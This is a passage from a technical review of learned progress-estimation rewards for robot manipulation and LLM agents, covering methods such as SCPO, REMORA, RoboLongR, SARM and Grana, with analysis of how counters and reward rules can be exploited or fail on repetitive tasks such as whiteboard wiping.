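*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to train language-model agents, which act by writing text commands. Its main test is ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. An agent has up to 50 steps and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. A failed attempt may contain many correct steps, but ordinary training discourages them along with the mistakes.

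The method, SCPO, starts with eight attempts at the same task. If at least one succeeds, SCPO uses the longest success as a reference. A separate text model, which doesn't change during training, rates the similarity of each step in a failed attempt to each step in the reference. A failed step receives credit if its similarity s is at least 0.6 and the matching position lies beyond every position that has already earned credit. The amount is

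(s − 0.4) / 0.6

so a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.83, before a weighting factor of 0.5. The credit affects only individual steps and leaves the attempt's overall result as a failure. Each position earns credit once, so an agent can't gain more by walking between the same two rooms.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld. Removing the rule against repeated credit reduced this to 90.1%. Success fell from 88.6% to 66.5% on examining an object under a lamp and from 90.9% to 77.8% on placing two objects, but rose by 2 to 4 points on three easier groups of tasks.

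Xu and colleagues conclude that the rule prevents inflated rewards for repetition. That is plausible, but the evidence for the overall effect is weak. Each figure averages three training runs, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6 points, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. Processing the failed steps in time order, instead of the default order by text length, lowered success by almost as much (3.3 points).

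### Useful repetition also goes unpaid

Highest-so-far rules stop rewarding repetition even when it is useful. Suppose RARM uses a demonstration of the four-stroke whiteboard task, cut into 40 clips with ten per stroke. The dirt is invisible, so the first clip of the robot's first stroke matches the first clip of each demonstrated stroke equally well. If RARM always picks the earliest match, the first stroke earns 10 and the other three earn nothing. If it always picks the latest, the first stroke also earns 10 and leaves p at the end of the demonstration. Either way, the robot can earn no more progress reward after the first stroke, when three quarters of the dirt is still on the board.

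The confidence threshold doesn't help, because all four matches here are strong and the threshold doesn't test whether a match is unique. A threshold on the gap between the best and second-best matches would detect the ambiguity, but it would then withhold reward for the whole task.

SCPO's matching procedure looks for the next position in the reference instead of searching all of it. If it processed the whiteboard strokes in time order, each of the first four would match the corresponding stroke in the reference, and a fifth would earn nothing. It would still reward four strokes across a clean board. One unexpected movement could also send the matcher back to the beginning, and the robot would then have to repeat strokes without credit before it reached a new position. This behaviour follows from the published algorithm, but no robot experiment has tested it.

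Repetition causes less trouble when the rule tracks something that the repetition changes. In *Escape Without a Recipe*, Promit, Chakma and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Mars rover to free itself from loose soil, where rocking back and forth can help. One reward term is proportional to signed forward speed, so moving backward subtracts as much reward as returning adds. A second term rewards traction only when the rover moves beyond its farthest point so far. Rocking over the same ground therefore produces no net reward from either term, but the rover is rewarded when rocking carries it slightly farther.

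At the deepest burial, the learned policies escaped in 62.5% of trials on average, compared with 22% for the best of ten scripted manoeuvres. The five training runs ranged from 28% to 81%. No experiment removed the traction term to measure its effect. The rover's reward also relied on exact positions from the simulator. On the whiteboard, the equivalent would be the amount of dirt removed, which an estimator could only infer from the strokes so far.

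## Progress models with memory

A progress model can only score the first and fourth wipes of a whiteboard differently if it has some record of what has already happened. The record can be much smaller than the video, but it has to contain the information that the model needs and can't get from the current frame.

### What the memory has to hold

In the four-stroke whiteboard task, the model has to remember how many strokes the robot has finished. In other tasks, it has to remember which subtasks are complete. A closed drawer looks the same with or without a cup inside, so the robot may have finished the task or skipped the cup. The memory also has to be updated when completed work is undone. If the robot stores the cup and then knocks it out while reaching for something else, the cup no longer counts as stored. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend a compact record of completed,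 pending and invalidated subgoals.

A model that receives every frame has these facts somewhere in its input, but it may not extract them. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by having five existing models score one hand-marked subtask at a time, with an instruction that included whatever the model needed to know about the past. Average errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points out of 100. Part of this gain came from starting each subtask at its true progress value. When each subtask instead started from the model's own previous estimate, errors fell by only 7% to 70%, depending on the model.

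Some models also skip most of the history. Zhang and colleagues ran Robometer on eight frames from each recording so far. They show that if an event lasts L frames out of t, a model that draws B frames at random misses it with probability

(1 − L/t)ᴮ

Eight frames chosen at random from a 400-frame recording would miss a ten-frame button press 82% of the time. Eight evenly spaced frames are too few to count even four regular strokes, because counting them takes more than two frames per stroke.

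### A stroke counter and how a robot can fool it

Suppose a counter keeps the number of finished strokes, k, and s is again the fraction of the current stroke that the sponge has completed. The correct score is then

p = (k + s)/4

The sawtooth score was 0.375 + s/4. Replacing the constant with k/4 turns the sawtooth into a straight line from 0 to 1.

The counter also fixes the rewards. Under the signed-change rule, every stroke adds 0.25 and none begins with a negative reward. The highest-so-far rule now rewards all four strokes instead of only the first. If the counter stops at four, a fifth stroke adds no reward under either rule, so a robot can't keep collecting reward from extra strokes on a clean board.

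However, if the counter treats each trip of the gripper to the right and back as a stroke, a robot can reach a score of 1 by waving the sponge in the air in front of the board four times, without removing any dirt. Waving may also be easier to learn than wiping, because the robot doesn't have to control its pressure on the board.

Requiring contact would prevent this. In *CycleManip*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2025) evaluate robots on repetitive tasks by counting peaks in an object's motion for shaking and stirring, and contact events for hammering and cutting. They checked 100 results per task by hand and found the counts reliable. But the policies had learned by copying demonstrations, so they were not rewarded for fooling the counter, as they would be if the count were their reward.

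Contact can also be too weak to have any effect. In a button-pressing task from *FM-VLA* (2026), a press counts only if the button clicks, so soft taps don't count. Wiping a whiteboard makes no click, so the counter would need further conditions on pressure and coverage to exclude light touches or four wipes of the same narrow strip.

A separate reward for a board that is actually clean would give better protection. If the count is part of the state and affects the reward only through potential-based shaping, with zero potential at the end of the episode, a bad counter can slow learning but can't make waving the sponge in the air the best policy.

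### Reward machines

A *reward machine* formalizes a reward with this kind of memory. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule that gives the next state after each event, and a rule that gives the reward. A labelling function converts what happens in the environment into events. For the whiteboard, five states represent zero to four finished strokes. Each valid stroke moves the machine to the next state and gives a reward of 0.25, and the last state gives no further reward.

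Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the reward machine as holding just enough memory to restore that assumption. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give the condition for a robot that can't observe everything. The algorithm must be able to predict the next observation and reward from the current observation, the action and the machine's state as well as it could from the full history.

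A reward machine has a finite set of states, which limits what it can remember. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that such a machine can't represent rewards that depend on an open-ended count of visits to a state, though it can count to a fixed number such as four. On a real robot, the labelling function is harder to get right, because if it outputs "valid stroke" while the sponge is in the air, the machine will still give the reward.

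The policy needs memory as well. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents to find an invisible path through a grid, where each step off the path sent the agent back to the start. Adding a reward for progress along the path raised the success rate of one network with memory, RetNet, from 16% to 75%. An agent without memory stayed at about 5%. Similarly, a wiping policy that couldn't tell how many strokes it had made would get limited benefit from a reward that counted them correctly.

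### REMORA's memory

Reward machines need someone to define the events. REMORA, the progress estimator that Wang and colleagues developed, learns what to remember from labeled recordings. It works with a robot that has a camera on its head and one on each wrist, and it keeps eight memory slots per camera. Each slot holds a list of numbers. For every new frame, the model takes these steps:

1. It compares the slots with the new image and drafts new contents, C, for them.
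2. It computes a gate G, between 0 and 1, for each number in the slots, and mixes the old contents M with the draft: new M = (1 − G)M + GC. It then rescales the result.
3. It compares the image with the updated slots and adds the relevant information to the image features.
4. It combines these features with the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values from 0 to 1.
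5. It selects one of these values as the progress score.

A gate value near 0 keeps an old fact, such as whether the robot has already scanned a bottle, and a value near 1 overwrites it. The memory stays the same size no matter how long the attempt lasts.

During training, error signals don't travel back through the memory from one frame to the next, so a wrong score at frame 300 doesn't directly adjust what the model stored at frame 100. The model can still learn to keep useful information, but training it this way seems a weak way to teach it to count.

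### Choosing the peak nearest the last estimate

The predicted distribution may have several peaks. For example, a robot with an empty gripper could be about to pick up a bottle (a score of 0.1) or returning to rest after storing it (0.9). If the model assigns these probabilities of 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.42, a score at which the robot should be holding the bottle. The median is 0.1, but it jumps to 0.9 as soon as the second probability passes 50%.

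REMORA instead selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. If that estimate was 0.88, it selects 0.9, even though 0.1 is more probable. The score can still fall, for example when a robot drops a bottle, because the peak near the old estimate should disappear and the nearest remaining peak may be lower. However, a wrong choice can persist as long as the distribution keeps a peak nearby.

In the whiteboard task, this rule could count strokes by itself. Suppose the model can detect the sponge's position and direction but not which stroke is under way. If s is the fraction of the current stroke completed, the model's distribution has peaks at s/4, (1 + s)/4, (2 + s)/4 and (3 + s)/4. At the end of the first stroke, the estimate is just below 0.25. When the second begins, the peaks are at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the rule picks 0.25 and the score keeps rising.

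A policy could exploit this too. Suppose the sponge only moves between 45% and 55% of the way across the board. When it reaches the 45% point moving left, the estimate is 0.194. When it turns right, the nearest peaks are at 0.056 and 0.306. The second is closer, so the score advances to the next stroke. Each short movement across the middle and back would earn as much as a full stroke. This calculation assumes an ideal distribution and no help from REMORA's visual memory, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the model on wiping.

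### Targets that fall during errors

Wang and colleagues trained and tested REMORA on ReSTEP, a dataset they collected for this purpose. It contains 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot, about 15.7 hours in total. In 1,953 recordings, the robot centres a parcel, flips it to show its label, pushes it away and returns to rest, skipping any step the parcel doesn't need. In the other 1,203, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns it so that a camera can scan its code, places it in a basket and resets.

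Annotators marked the start and end of each stage and every interval in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a drop. They found 400 such intervals in the bottle recordings but only 18 in the parcel recordings. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset contains recoveries but no unrecovered failures.

Each stage has a fixed share of total progress, based on how long it usually takes. The target rises linearly within a stage until an error begins. It then falls at the same rate, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below 0. After the error, it rises fast enough to reach the correct value at the end of the stage.

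Suppose a stage runs from frame 100 to frame 200 and covers progress from 0.2 to 0.5. The target rises by 0.003 per frame and reaches 0.32 at frame 140. If an error lasts from frame 140 to frame 160, the target falls to 0.26. It then rises by 0.006 per frame to reach 0.5 at frame 200.

The depth of the dip therefore depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes. Dropping a bottle over 5 frames lowers the target less than fumbling it for 30, even if the fumble undoes no progress. Qin and colleagues found that their model learned the order of states around a retry less well from dips written into the target than from direct comparisons. The rule does suit a jammed peg if annotators mark the crooked push as the error, because the target would then start to rise when the robot pulls the peg out.

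### How REMORA compares with SARM

Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier model that divides a task into stages, and trained both on the same targets. They also tested versions that replaced the recurrent memory with a fixed window of four frames, and a version that used the median of the distribution. Errors in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlations compare the order of the scores with the order of the targets.

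| Model | Parcel error | Parcel correlation | Bottle error | Bottle correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.0110 | 0.999 | 0.0331 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with the median | 0.0109 | 0.999 | 0.0604 | 0.870 |
| Four frames from the last 0.1 seconds | 0.0149 | 0.986 | – | – |
| Four frames from the last second | 0.0120 | 0.996 | – | – |
| Four frames from the last 3 seconds | 0.0114 | 0.997 | – | – |
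| SARM | 0.0177 | 0.988 | 0.0347 | 0.978 |

The nearest-peak rule made the largest difference. On the bottle task, it reduced the error by 45%, and without it REMORA would have done much worse than SARM. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake, the median did slightly better than the rule. This supports the idea that the rule helps when mistakes make progress ambiguous.

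The evidence for the recurrent memory is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared it with a three-second window only on the parcel task, where its error was just 3% lower. Neither task requires the robot to repeat a stage a set number of times, so a long memory is of little use in them.

SARM ordered progress better than REMORA on the bottle task, although its average error was slightly higher. REMORA's scores were smoother on both tasks, and its error in how the slope changed from frame to frame was about a third of SARM's. Less jitter should help a reward based on changes in the score, but Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on REMORA's scores, so the effect on learning is unknown.

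### Teaching a reward model the order of a task

RoboLongR uses its scores as a reward. Chen and colleagues designed it to stop a robot from getting credit for a late step when an earlier one is missing, for example when the robot closes an empty drawer.

The model's attention covers 100 frames at a time, and a recurrent state carries forward information from earlier frames. This state resets at the start of each attempt. In the first round of training, the target for frame t is (t/T)², so the halfway point is labeled 0.25. In the second round, the targets are the model's own predictions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

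Successful demonstrations never show a robot closing the drawer too early, so Chen and colleagues create such examples. They cut each demonstration into segments, and in the second round they place the cuts where the predicted progress curve bends sharply. For half of the simulated demonstrations, they add a training copy with two neighbouring segments swapped, so "open, place, close" becomes "open, close, place". Frames before the swap keep their labels, and every frame from the swap onwards is labelled 0. To fit both versions, the model has to use its memory of what came before each segment.

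Shuffling segments can't help with steps that look identical. If the segments matched the four whiteboard strokes, swapping two of them would produce the same video but with targets of 0. With one shuffled copy for every two originals, the model's best output during the last two strokes would be two thirds of the correct score. Segment boundaries would rarely match the strokes exactly, but the strokes would still have no visible order for the model to learn.

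The policy first imitates 20 demonstrations of a new task, then practises with the progress score as its reward at every step. During practice, the method flags any failed attempt in which the score exceeded 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, it makes one training update that pulls every score in those attempts towards 0. An unflagged attempt resets the count.

This correction is more selective than PROGRESSOR's push-back, but it still treats the whole attempt as wrong. If a robot failed three times by dropping the sponge after three good strokes, the correction would lower the scores for the good strokes too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correction can suppress valid partial progress and make the reward drift.

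### Policies trained with RoboLongR

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and a collection of real recordings, then trained policies on 18 other long tasks. Each result in the table averages three training runs per task, with 50 trials per run.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| Success reward only | 6.8% |
| Stage prediction with a penalty on falling stage estimates | 20.1% |
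| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |
| RoboLongR without reordered demonstrations | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR without correction after failures | 28.4% |
| RoboLongR with one round of reward training | 28.8% |
| RoboLongR without recurrent memory | 28.9% |
| RoboLongR without the stage schedule | 29.8% |

The stage schedule changes a label that indicates which phase of the demonstrations the policy should draw on. The schedule starts with the last phase and moves towards the first as the policy succeeds more often. A third round of reward training raised the success rate only to 32.0%.

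RoboLongR did better than ReWiND on all 18 tasks. Its lead was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites, such as opening a drawer before filling it, and 4.2 points on tasks with a flexible order, such as setting a table. Most of the gain came from reordered demonstrations. Removing the recurrent memory reduced performance by only 2.9 points, perhaps because the 100-frame attention window still covered many of the relevant events.

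The method with the penalty used the same kind of network as RoboLongR and the same correction after failures. It also predicted the current stage, and training penalised any drop in that prediction from one step to the next. It did worse than RoboLongR without reordered demonstrations. The two differ in more than the penalty, but the result does not support the idea that penalising drops in the predicted stage can replace examples of steps in the wrong order.

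Chen and colleagues also tested the scores directly, using 180 held-out demonstrations and a copy of each with some segments swapped. RoboLongR gave the original a higher average score than the copy in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND, barely better than chance. As a control, they replaced a segment with the same step from another demonstration. This lowered RoboLongR's average score by 0.05, while swaps lowered it by 0.40, so cuts in the video alone don't explain the drop from swapping.

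The control is imperfect because the two kinds of cut can look different, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Some test swaps were also the same type as those in training, which gives RoboLongR an advantage. Chen and colleagues also warn that the zero targets can penalise valid alternative orders and recoveries. If a robot closes an empty drawer, notices the mistake and reopens it, the reversal is necessary, but training on shuffled copies could keep the robot's score low.

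### Board wiping and the incentive to wait

On a real robot arm, policies trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials across four tasks, compared with 10 for ReWiND. The difference was smallest on a task that involved picking up a tool and wiping a marked region of a board, where RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 5. With ten trials each, that difference could easily be chance (the 95% intervals are 40% to 89% for RoboLongR and 24% to 76% for ReWiND).

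Unlike the whiteboard example, the board-wiping task required a clean marked region rather than a set number of strokes, and the camera could detect the result. In a failed attempt that skipped a prerequisite, RoboLongR's score rose modestly near the end as the board came to look clean, but it stayed below the score for a valid attempt.

Memory doesn't remove the incentive to prolong an unfinished attempt, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their per-step reward creates this incentive. The correction would eventually catch a robot that hovered at 0.9 and failed three times in a row, but not one that waited at 0.9 and finished just before the 500-step limit. Waiting would still earn more than twice as much as finishing promptly.

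In RoboLongR, only the reward model receives the history. The policy has no memory and receives only the current images and robot state, so on the whiteboard with invisible dirt, it couldn't tell the second stroke from the fourth, even if every reward were correct.

### Which tests involve counting

The clearest evidence that memory helps a robot count comes from policies that imitate demonstrations, such as those in *CycleManip* and *Memory VAM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The table separates tests that require counting from tests where stages only look similar.

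| Test | What it measures | True repetition? |
|---|---|---|
| ReSTEP, by Wang and colleagues | Progress scores | No, apart from retries after mistakes |
| 18 simulated tasks, by Chen and colleagues | Policies trained on progress scores | Some repeat a placement, but each one visibly changes the scene |
| Real board wiping, by Chen and colleagues | Policies trained on progress scores | Strokes may repeat, but nobody has to count them |
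| *ProgressCompass*, by Zhang and colleagues | Progress scores | Yes, in some recordings, such as eight button presses |
| *CycleManip*, by Wei and colleagues | Imitation policies | Yes, usually one to eight cycles |
| *Memory VAM*, by Jiang and colleagues | Imitation policies | Yes, in its counting tasks |

None of these tests trains a policy on a progress reward for a task that requires counting.

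Wei and colleagues trained policies to follow instructions such as "shake the bottle three times". An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task with the right number of cycles. Their policy receives the full history of the robot's hand movements, which takes little compute to process, and six images spread over the attempt. It also learns to predict its own progress as a side task. On eight simulated tasks, it succeeded in 53% to 97% of trials. None of the four competing policies, which used only the current frame or a short window, exceeded 48% on any task.

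History alone gave only part of this gain. On a real table-cleaning task, the best competing policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding the history raised this to 40%, but also raised the average error in the number of cycles from 0.9 to 1.6. Adding the progress prediction raised success to 100%, with no counting errors. As with the models in *ProgressCompass*, having the history in the input didn't ensure that the policy used it well.

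Jiang and colleagues added memory to policies that predict future video. Their method compresses all past frames into a fixed set of memory tokens, which it uses both to predict video and to choose actions. A separate output estimates whether the task is complete, so the robot can stop by itself.

On a real robot, the policy with memory succeeded in 95% of trials when it had to pick up a toy once, 100% when it had to do so three times, and 40% when it had to do so five times. The policy without memory failed every trial. Difficulty counting can't fully explain those failures, because it failed even when the task required only one pickup. It may not have detected when to stop.

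In simulation, the policy's success rate also fell as the count rose. One version moved a bowl three times in 90% of trials, five times in 35% and seven times in none. Another version's success rates for the same counts were 65%, 55% and 35%. Longer tasks give the robot more chances to drop something, so these figures include errors in both counting and movement.

In *NativeMEM* (2026), a policy with memory succeeded in only 5% of trials at pressing buttons a written number of times, even when another system read the numbers for it. But in a checkout task, the robot missed a grasp, tried again and still tracked its progress correctly. That one example suggests that the policy's memory can track completed work rather than attempts, which a stroke counter would also need to do.

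### A memory that only measures time

A policy with memory may appear to count when it has only learned how long the task usually takes. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tests for this with a task in which the robot has to repeat a movement a set number of times and then press a button. The test adds a period without repetitions to an attempt. *RoboMME* (2026) includes tasks of this kind, in which pressing too early or making extra repetitions counts as failure.

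In one setting with three required repetitions, a policy pressed the button too early in 22 attempts. In 19 of them it had completed only one repetition, which is what a policy that measures time would do. A policy that miscounted by one would have pressed after two. In some other settings, most early presses came after two repetitions, so elapsed time doesn't explain every mistake.

Progress models can learn the same shortcut. In the whiteboard example, a model that measured only elapsed time would fit the labels perfectly, but it would also reward a robot for standing still. The policy in *CycleManip* could learn a similar shortcut, because its side task uses time-based labels and its history grows by one entry at every step.

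If the demonstrations included pauses and changes of speed, elapsed time would predict the stroke count less well. The labels would also have to follow the strokes, for example with (k + s)/4, because time-based labels keep rising during a pause. Scoring a video of a motionless robot would then be a quick way to check whether the model had learned to count strokes or measure time.

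## Progress models that divide a task into subtasks

A stroke counter gives credit for finished strokes and then measures how much of the current one is done. Several progress models use the same arithmetic for tasks whose parts differ, such as mounting a wing on a model airplane, inserting a screw and tightening it. The model identifies the current subtask, estimates progress within it, and adds credit for the subtasks before it. With K subtasks of equal weight, k of them complete and progress p within the current one, the score is

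(k + p)/K

### How subtasks confine an error

If the model identifies the right subtask, the score lies between k/K and (k + 1)/K, even if its estimate of p is poor. Suppose inserting a peg is the seventh of nine subtasks. In the earlier jam example, a single-frame estimator lowered the peg's score by 0.14 when the robot backed the peg out. That drop now lowers the whole-task score by 0.14/9, or about 0.016, and the robot keeps all its credit for the first six subtasks.

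Dividing a task into subtasks also reduces aliasing between them. A gripper moving down towards a table might be about to pick up a screw or put down a drill. A model conditioned on the current subtask doesn't have to average the progress labels for the two.

Dividing the task into subtasks shrinks every change in the score, including the mistaken drop when the robot withdraws the peg. Seating the peg now adds at most 1/9, so the penalty for withdrawing it is the same fraction of that reward as before. A robot that learned only from changes in the score would therefore have the same reason to keep pushing. A separate success reward of fixed size would outweigh the smaller penalty more easily.

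### Finding the current subtask

*VICtoR* (Hung, Lo et al., 2024) identifies the current subtask from the state of the objects. GPT-4 splits an instruction into stages and lists the object states expected at the start of each, such as a closed drawer. An image classifier checks the actual states, and the stage whose list matches them is the current one. A second model picks the motion within that stage that best fits the image, such as reaching for the handle, and estimates how much of the motion is complete. The reward is the change in the total score between steps plus a success reward.

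In simulation, policies trained with VICtoR opened a box and picked up a block with 96.4% success, compared with 35.1% for the best competing learned reward. A version of VICtoR that rewarded only stages reached 22.8%, and one that rewarded stages and motions reached 29.7%. Nearly all the remaining gain came from estimating progress within each motion.

Hung and colleagues also tried to prevent reward exploitation. They trained the model on clips of arbitrary movement and gave no credit for progress within a motion when the model's confidence was too low. A confidence threshold below 0.1 failed to prevent exploitation, and one above 0.4 left the robot with too little signal to learn from. The policy experiments took object locations from the simulator, so they don't show how well the method works when there are detection errors.

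*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) introduces REDS, a reward model that doesn't need lists of object states. REDS compares recent video with a text description of each subtask and picks the closest match. Training makes its reward follow the number of completed subtasks and rise over the course of a demonstration. REDS then learns from the policy's own attempts. If the match with the current subtask becomes too weak, the method marks that subtask as failed and labels the rest of the attempt as part of it, so the robot can't get credit for later subtasks.

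On a real furniture-assembly task, 150 practice attempts with REDS raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. A competing method, DrS, raised it only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person identified the current subtask for it. However, Kim and colleagues report that REDS struggles with subtle changes, such as those made as the robot screws in a leg, and warn that it may give the wrong reward when different subtasks look alike. A task made of identical strokes involves both subtle changes and subtasks that look alike.

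### SARM's labels and predictors

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies T-shirt folding, a task for which time-based labels are especially poor. Flattening a crumpled shirt may take a few movements or many, so a flattened shirt can have a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their annotators marked where each subtask began and ended. In one set of recordings, picking up the shirt took 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre of the table 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. SARM uses these averages as fixed shares of total progress. The label for a frame is

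y = P + ατ

where P is the combined share of the earlier subtasks, α is the share of the current one, and τ is the fraction of the current subtask's duration that has passed. Halfway through flattening, the label is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.225. A flattened shirt that is ready to fold always gets 0.35, whether flattening took ten seconds or two minutes.

Within a subtask, this is still a time-based label, so it rises even during tugs that achieve nothing.

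SARM has two predictors, which both receive the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames taken a second apart. The first predictor chooses the most likely subtask. The second also receives that choice and estimates τ, and the formula above turns both outputs into a score. The team left recordings with mistakes out of the training data, so SARM's examples of lost progress come from clips played backwards, as in ReWiND.

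In one test, SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 real folding attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND. Without the reversed clips, SARM sorted 30 correctly.

SARM's advantage over ReWiND was smaller on a more repetitive task, in which a robot took dishes out of a rack one after another. SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly, and ReWiND classified 28. In one demonstration with eight dishes, SARM's score rose steadily for more than a minute and a half. This doesn't require keeping count, because the camera image shows how many dishes are left.

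### Weighting demonstrations

SARM's main use is in imitation learning. The method divides demonstrations into runs of 25 actions, each lasting a little under a second, and computes the change in score, d, over each run. The policy then imitates the runs with these weights:

- If d is above 0.01, the weight is 1. At this pace the whole task would take about 83 seconds, which only about the fastest 5% of demonstrations matched.
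- If d is negative, the weight is 0.
- Otherwise, the weight lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how d compares with the average change.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on T-shirt demonstrations in four ways. The table gives successes in 12 trials at the end of training.

| Training data | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| The 20 hours of demonstrations that took under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
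| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND's scores | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM's scores | 10 | 8 |

The last two rows use the same weighting rule, so the difference between them comes from the scores. Selecting fast demonstrations helped with flattened shirts but not with crumpled ones, perhaps because it removed many examples of difficult flattening.

The weighting rule can exclude reversals that the task needs. If SARM's score falls while a demonstrator frees a jammed peg, the withdrawal gets a weight of 0, and the policy never learns to imitate it. A robot that instead practises with a progress reward might discover the movement by chance.

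### SARM2 and actions shared between tasks

SARM needs new annotations and a new subtask predictor for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task-specific subtasks with 21 actions that occur in many tasks, including picking up, placing, folding, inserting and erasing. The model identifies the current action from about six seconds of video and uses it to select which of several small networks estimate progress, so it can estimate progress differently for folding and inserting.

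The target for the estimate is

−(T − t)/T

which is the time-based label t/T minus 1. SARM2 therefore gives up SARM's fixed shares. It also doesn't count completed subtasks, because an action such as "erase" can occur at many points in a task. On ten tasks, its mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.034 for a version without the action predictor and 0.036 for ReWiND.

In one policy experiment, a two-armed robot had to hold up a small whiteboard, wipe off all the letters and stop. After imitation alone, the policy succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, and offline reinforcement learning with SARM2's rewards raised this to 10. The robot then practised for three rounds, reaching 11 successes with a success reward alone, 13 with rewards from a fine-tuned Robometer and 18 with SARM2's rewards.

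This is good evidence that a progress reward can work for wiping when the result is visible. The letters show how much work remains, as visible dirt would in the four-stroke example. SARM2's action predictor was also right 96% of the time on this task, but it only had to recognise erasing, not identify the current stroke.

Before the practice rounds, annotators spent two to three hours labelling about 100 of the policy's attempts. They marked each segment as fast progress, slow progress, an adjustment or a mistake, and both SARM2 and Robometer learned from these labels. An adjustment brings neither a reward nor a penalty, so the policy would not be penalised for withdrawing a jammed peg if annotators labelled the withdrawal as an adjustment.

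The method did less well on crumpled shorts, which often need several attempts at flattening. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 12 of 12 when the shorts started flat. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to the reward model, which couldn't reliably detect whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter.

### Grana's formula and labels

Grana returns to an explicit count of completed subtasks. It receives an ordered list of subtasks in words and images from eight moments around the one it is scoring. A vision-language model first selects the unfinished subtask and then estimates its progress. Because the subtasks are text, a user can apply the same model to a new task by writing a new list.

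The score is (k + p)/K. In the airplane example from *Grana*, the robot has completed six of nine subtasks (k = 6, K = 9) and is halfway through inserting a screw (p = 0.5), so the score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot drops the screw, p returns to 0 and the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67, because the robot keeps credit for the subtasks it has completed, such as mounting the wing.

To train the model, annotators mark the subtask boundaries and any stretches of poor execution. They use two labels:

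- *Suboptimal* execution is poor but hasn't failed physically, as when a screw is misaligned but still in the gripper.
- *Regressed* execution has lost the progress made in the subtask, as when the screw falls.

Unmarked stretches count as normal. A program converts the marks into a progress curve, so annotators don't have to choose numbers. In a study with 12 annotators, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without revision, compared with 76% when annotators scored progress directly. Marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for direct scoring.

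Within one uninterrupted attempt, progress rises 20 times as fast during normal execution as during suboptimal execution. Regression resets it to 0. If an attempt at inserting the screw ends in regression after t seconds, its progress just before the reset is

0.95 × min(1, t/9)

The constants come from test recordings, in which the fastest robot took about nine seconds to reach the point just before insertion. In one recording, the robot lost the screw after 8.3 seconds, by which time local progress had risen to 0.88 and the whole-task score to 0.76. The score then fell to 0.67 and stayed there for 19 seconds while the robot picked up the drill too early, put it back and returned for the screw. It rose to 7/9, or 0.78, as the second attempt succeeded.

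The height of the peak depends on how long the attempt lasted, not on how close the screw was to the hole. The peak would also reach 0.95 if a robot fumbled for nine seconds before dropping the screw.

These labels suit a jammed peg better than a rule that treats every withdrawal as lost progress. The peg is misaligned but still in the gripper, so an annotator would probably mark the withdrawal as suboptimal. Suppose a successful insertion takes 12 seconds, and the robot spends 4 of them backing the peg out and straightening it. The local progress during those 4 seconds is

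4 / (4 + 20 × 8) = 0.024

The score rises very slightly, which is the right direction. The estimator still has to recognise the situation from the images.

### When the model selects the wrong subtask

An ordinary training target for p would not train the model to compensate when it selects the wrong subtask. Suppose the screw is halfway in, but the model selects the next subtask, tightening the screw. If it estimated p as 0.5, the score would be 7.5/9 instead of 6.5/9.

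Grana therefore also trains on subtasks that the model has selected wrongly. If k\* is the true current subtask and k is the selected one, the target for local progress is

- 1 if k comes before k\*, because that subtask is complete
- p if k is k\*
- 0 if k comes after k\*

The target for tightening would then be 0, giving a whole-task score of 7/9. If the model selected the previous subtask instead, the target would be 1 and the score 6/9. An error of one position therefore moves the score only to the nearest boundary in that direction, but an error of several positions still causes a large jump.

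Results on assembling a red toy car show how much selecting the right subtask matters. Without any training on that task, Grana selected the right subtask 69% of the time, and its typical error was 1.38 subtasks. The error fell to 0.49 when Grana's estimates of local progress were combined with subtask selections from OpenAI's GPT-6, which were right 87% of the time. Training on 15 labelled recordings of the task raised Grana's own accuracy to 95% and lowered its error to 0.39.

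### Accuracy on new and long tasks

Grana's main training covered 200 tasks, most of them short. On 50 other tasks, its root-mean-square error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the next best model. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.29 if progress were spread evenly over the scale.

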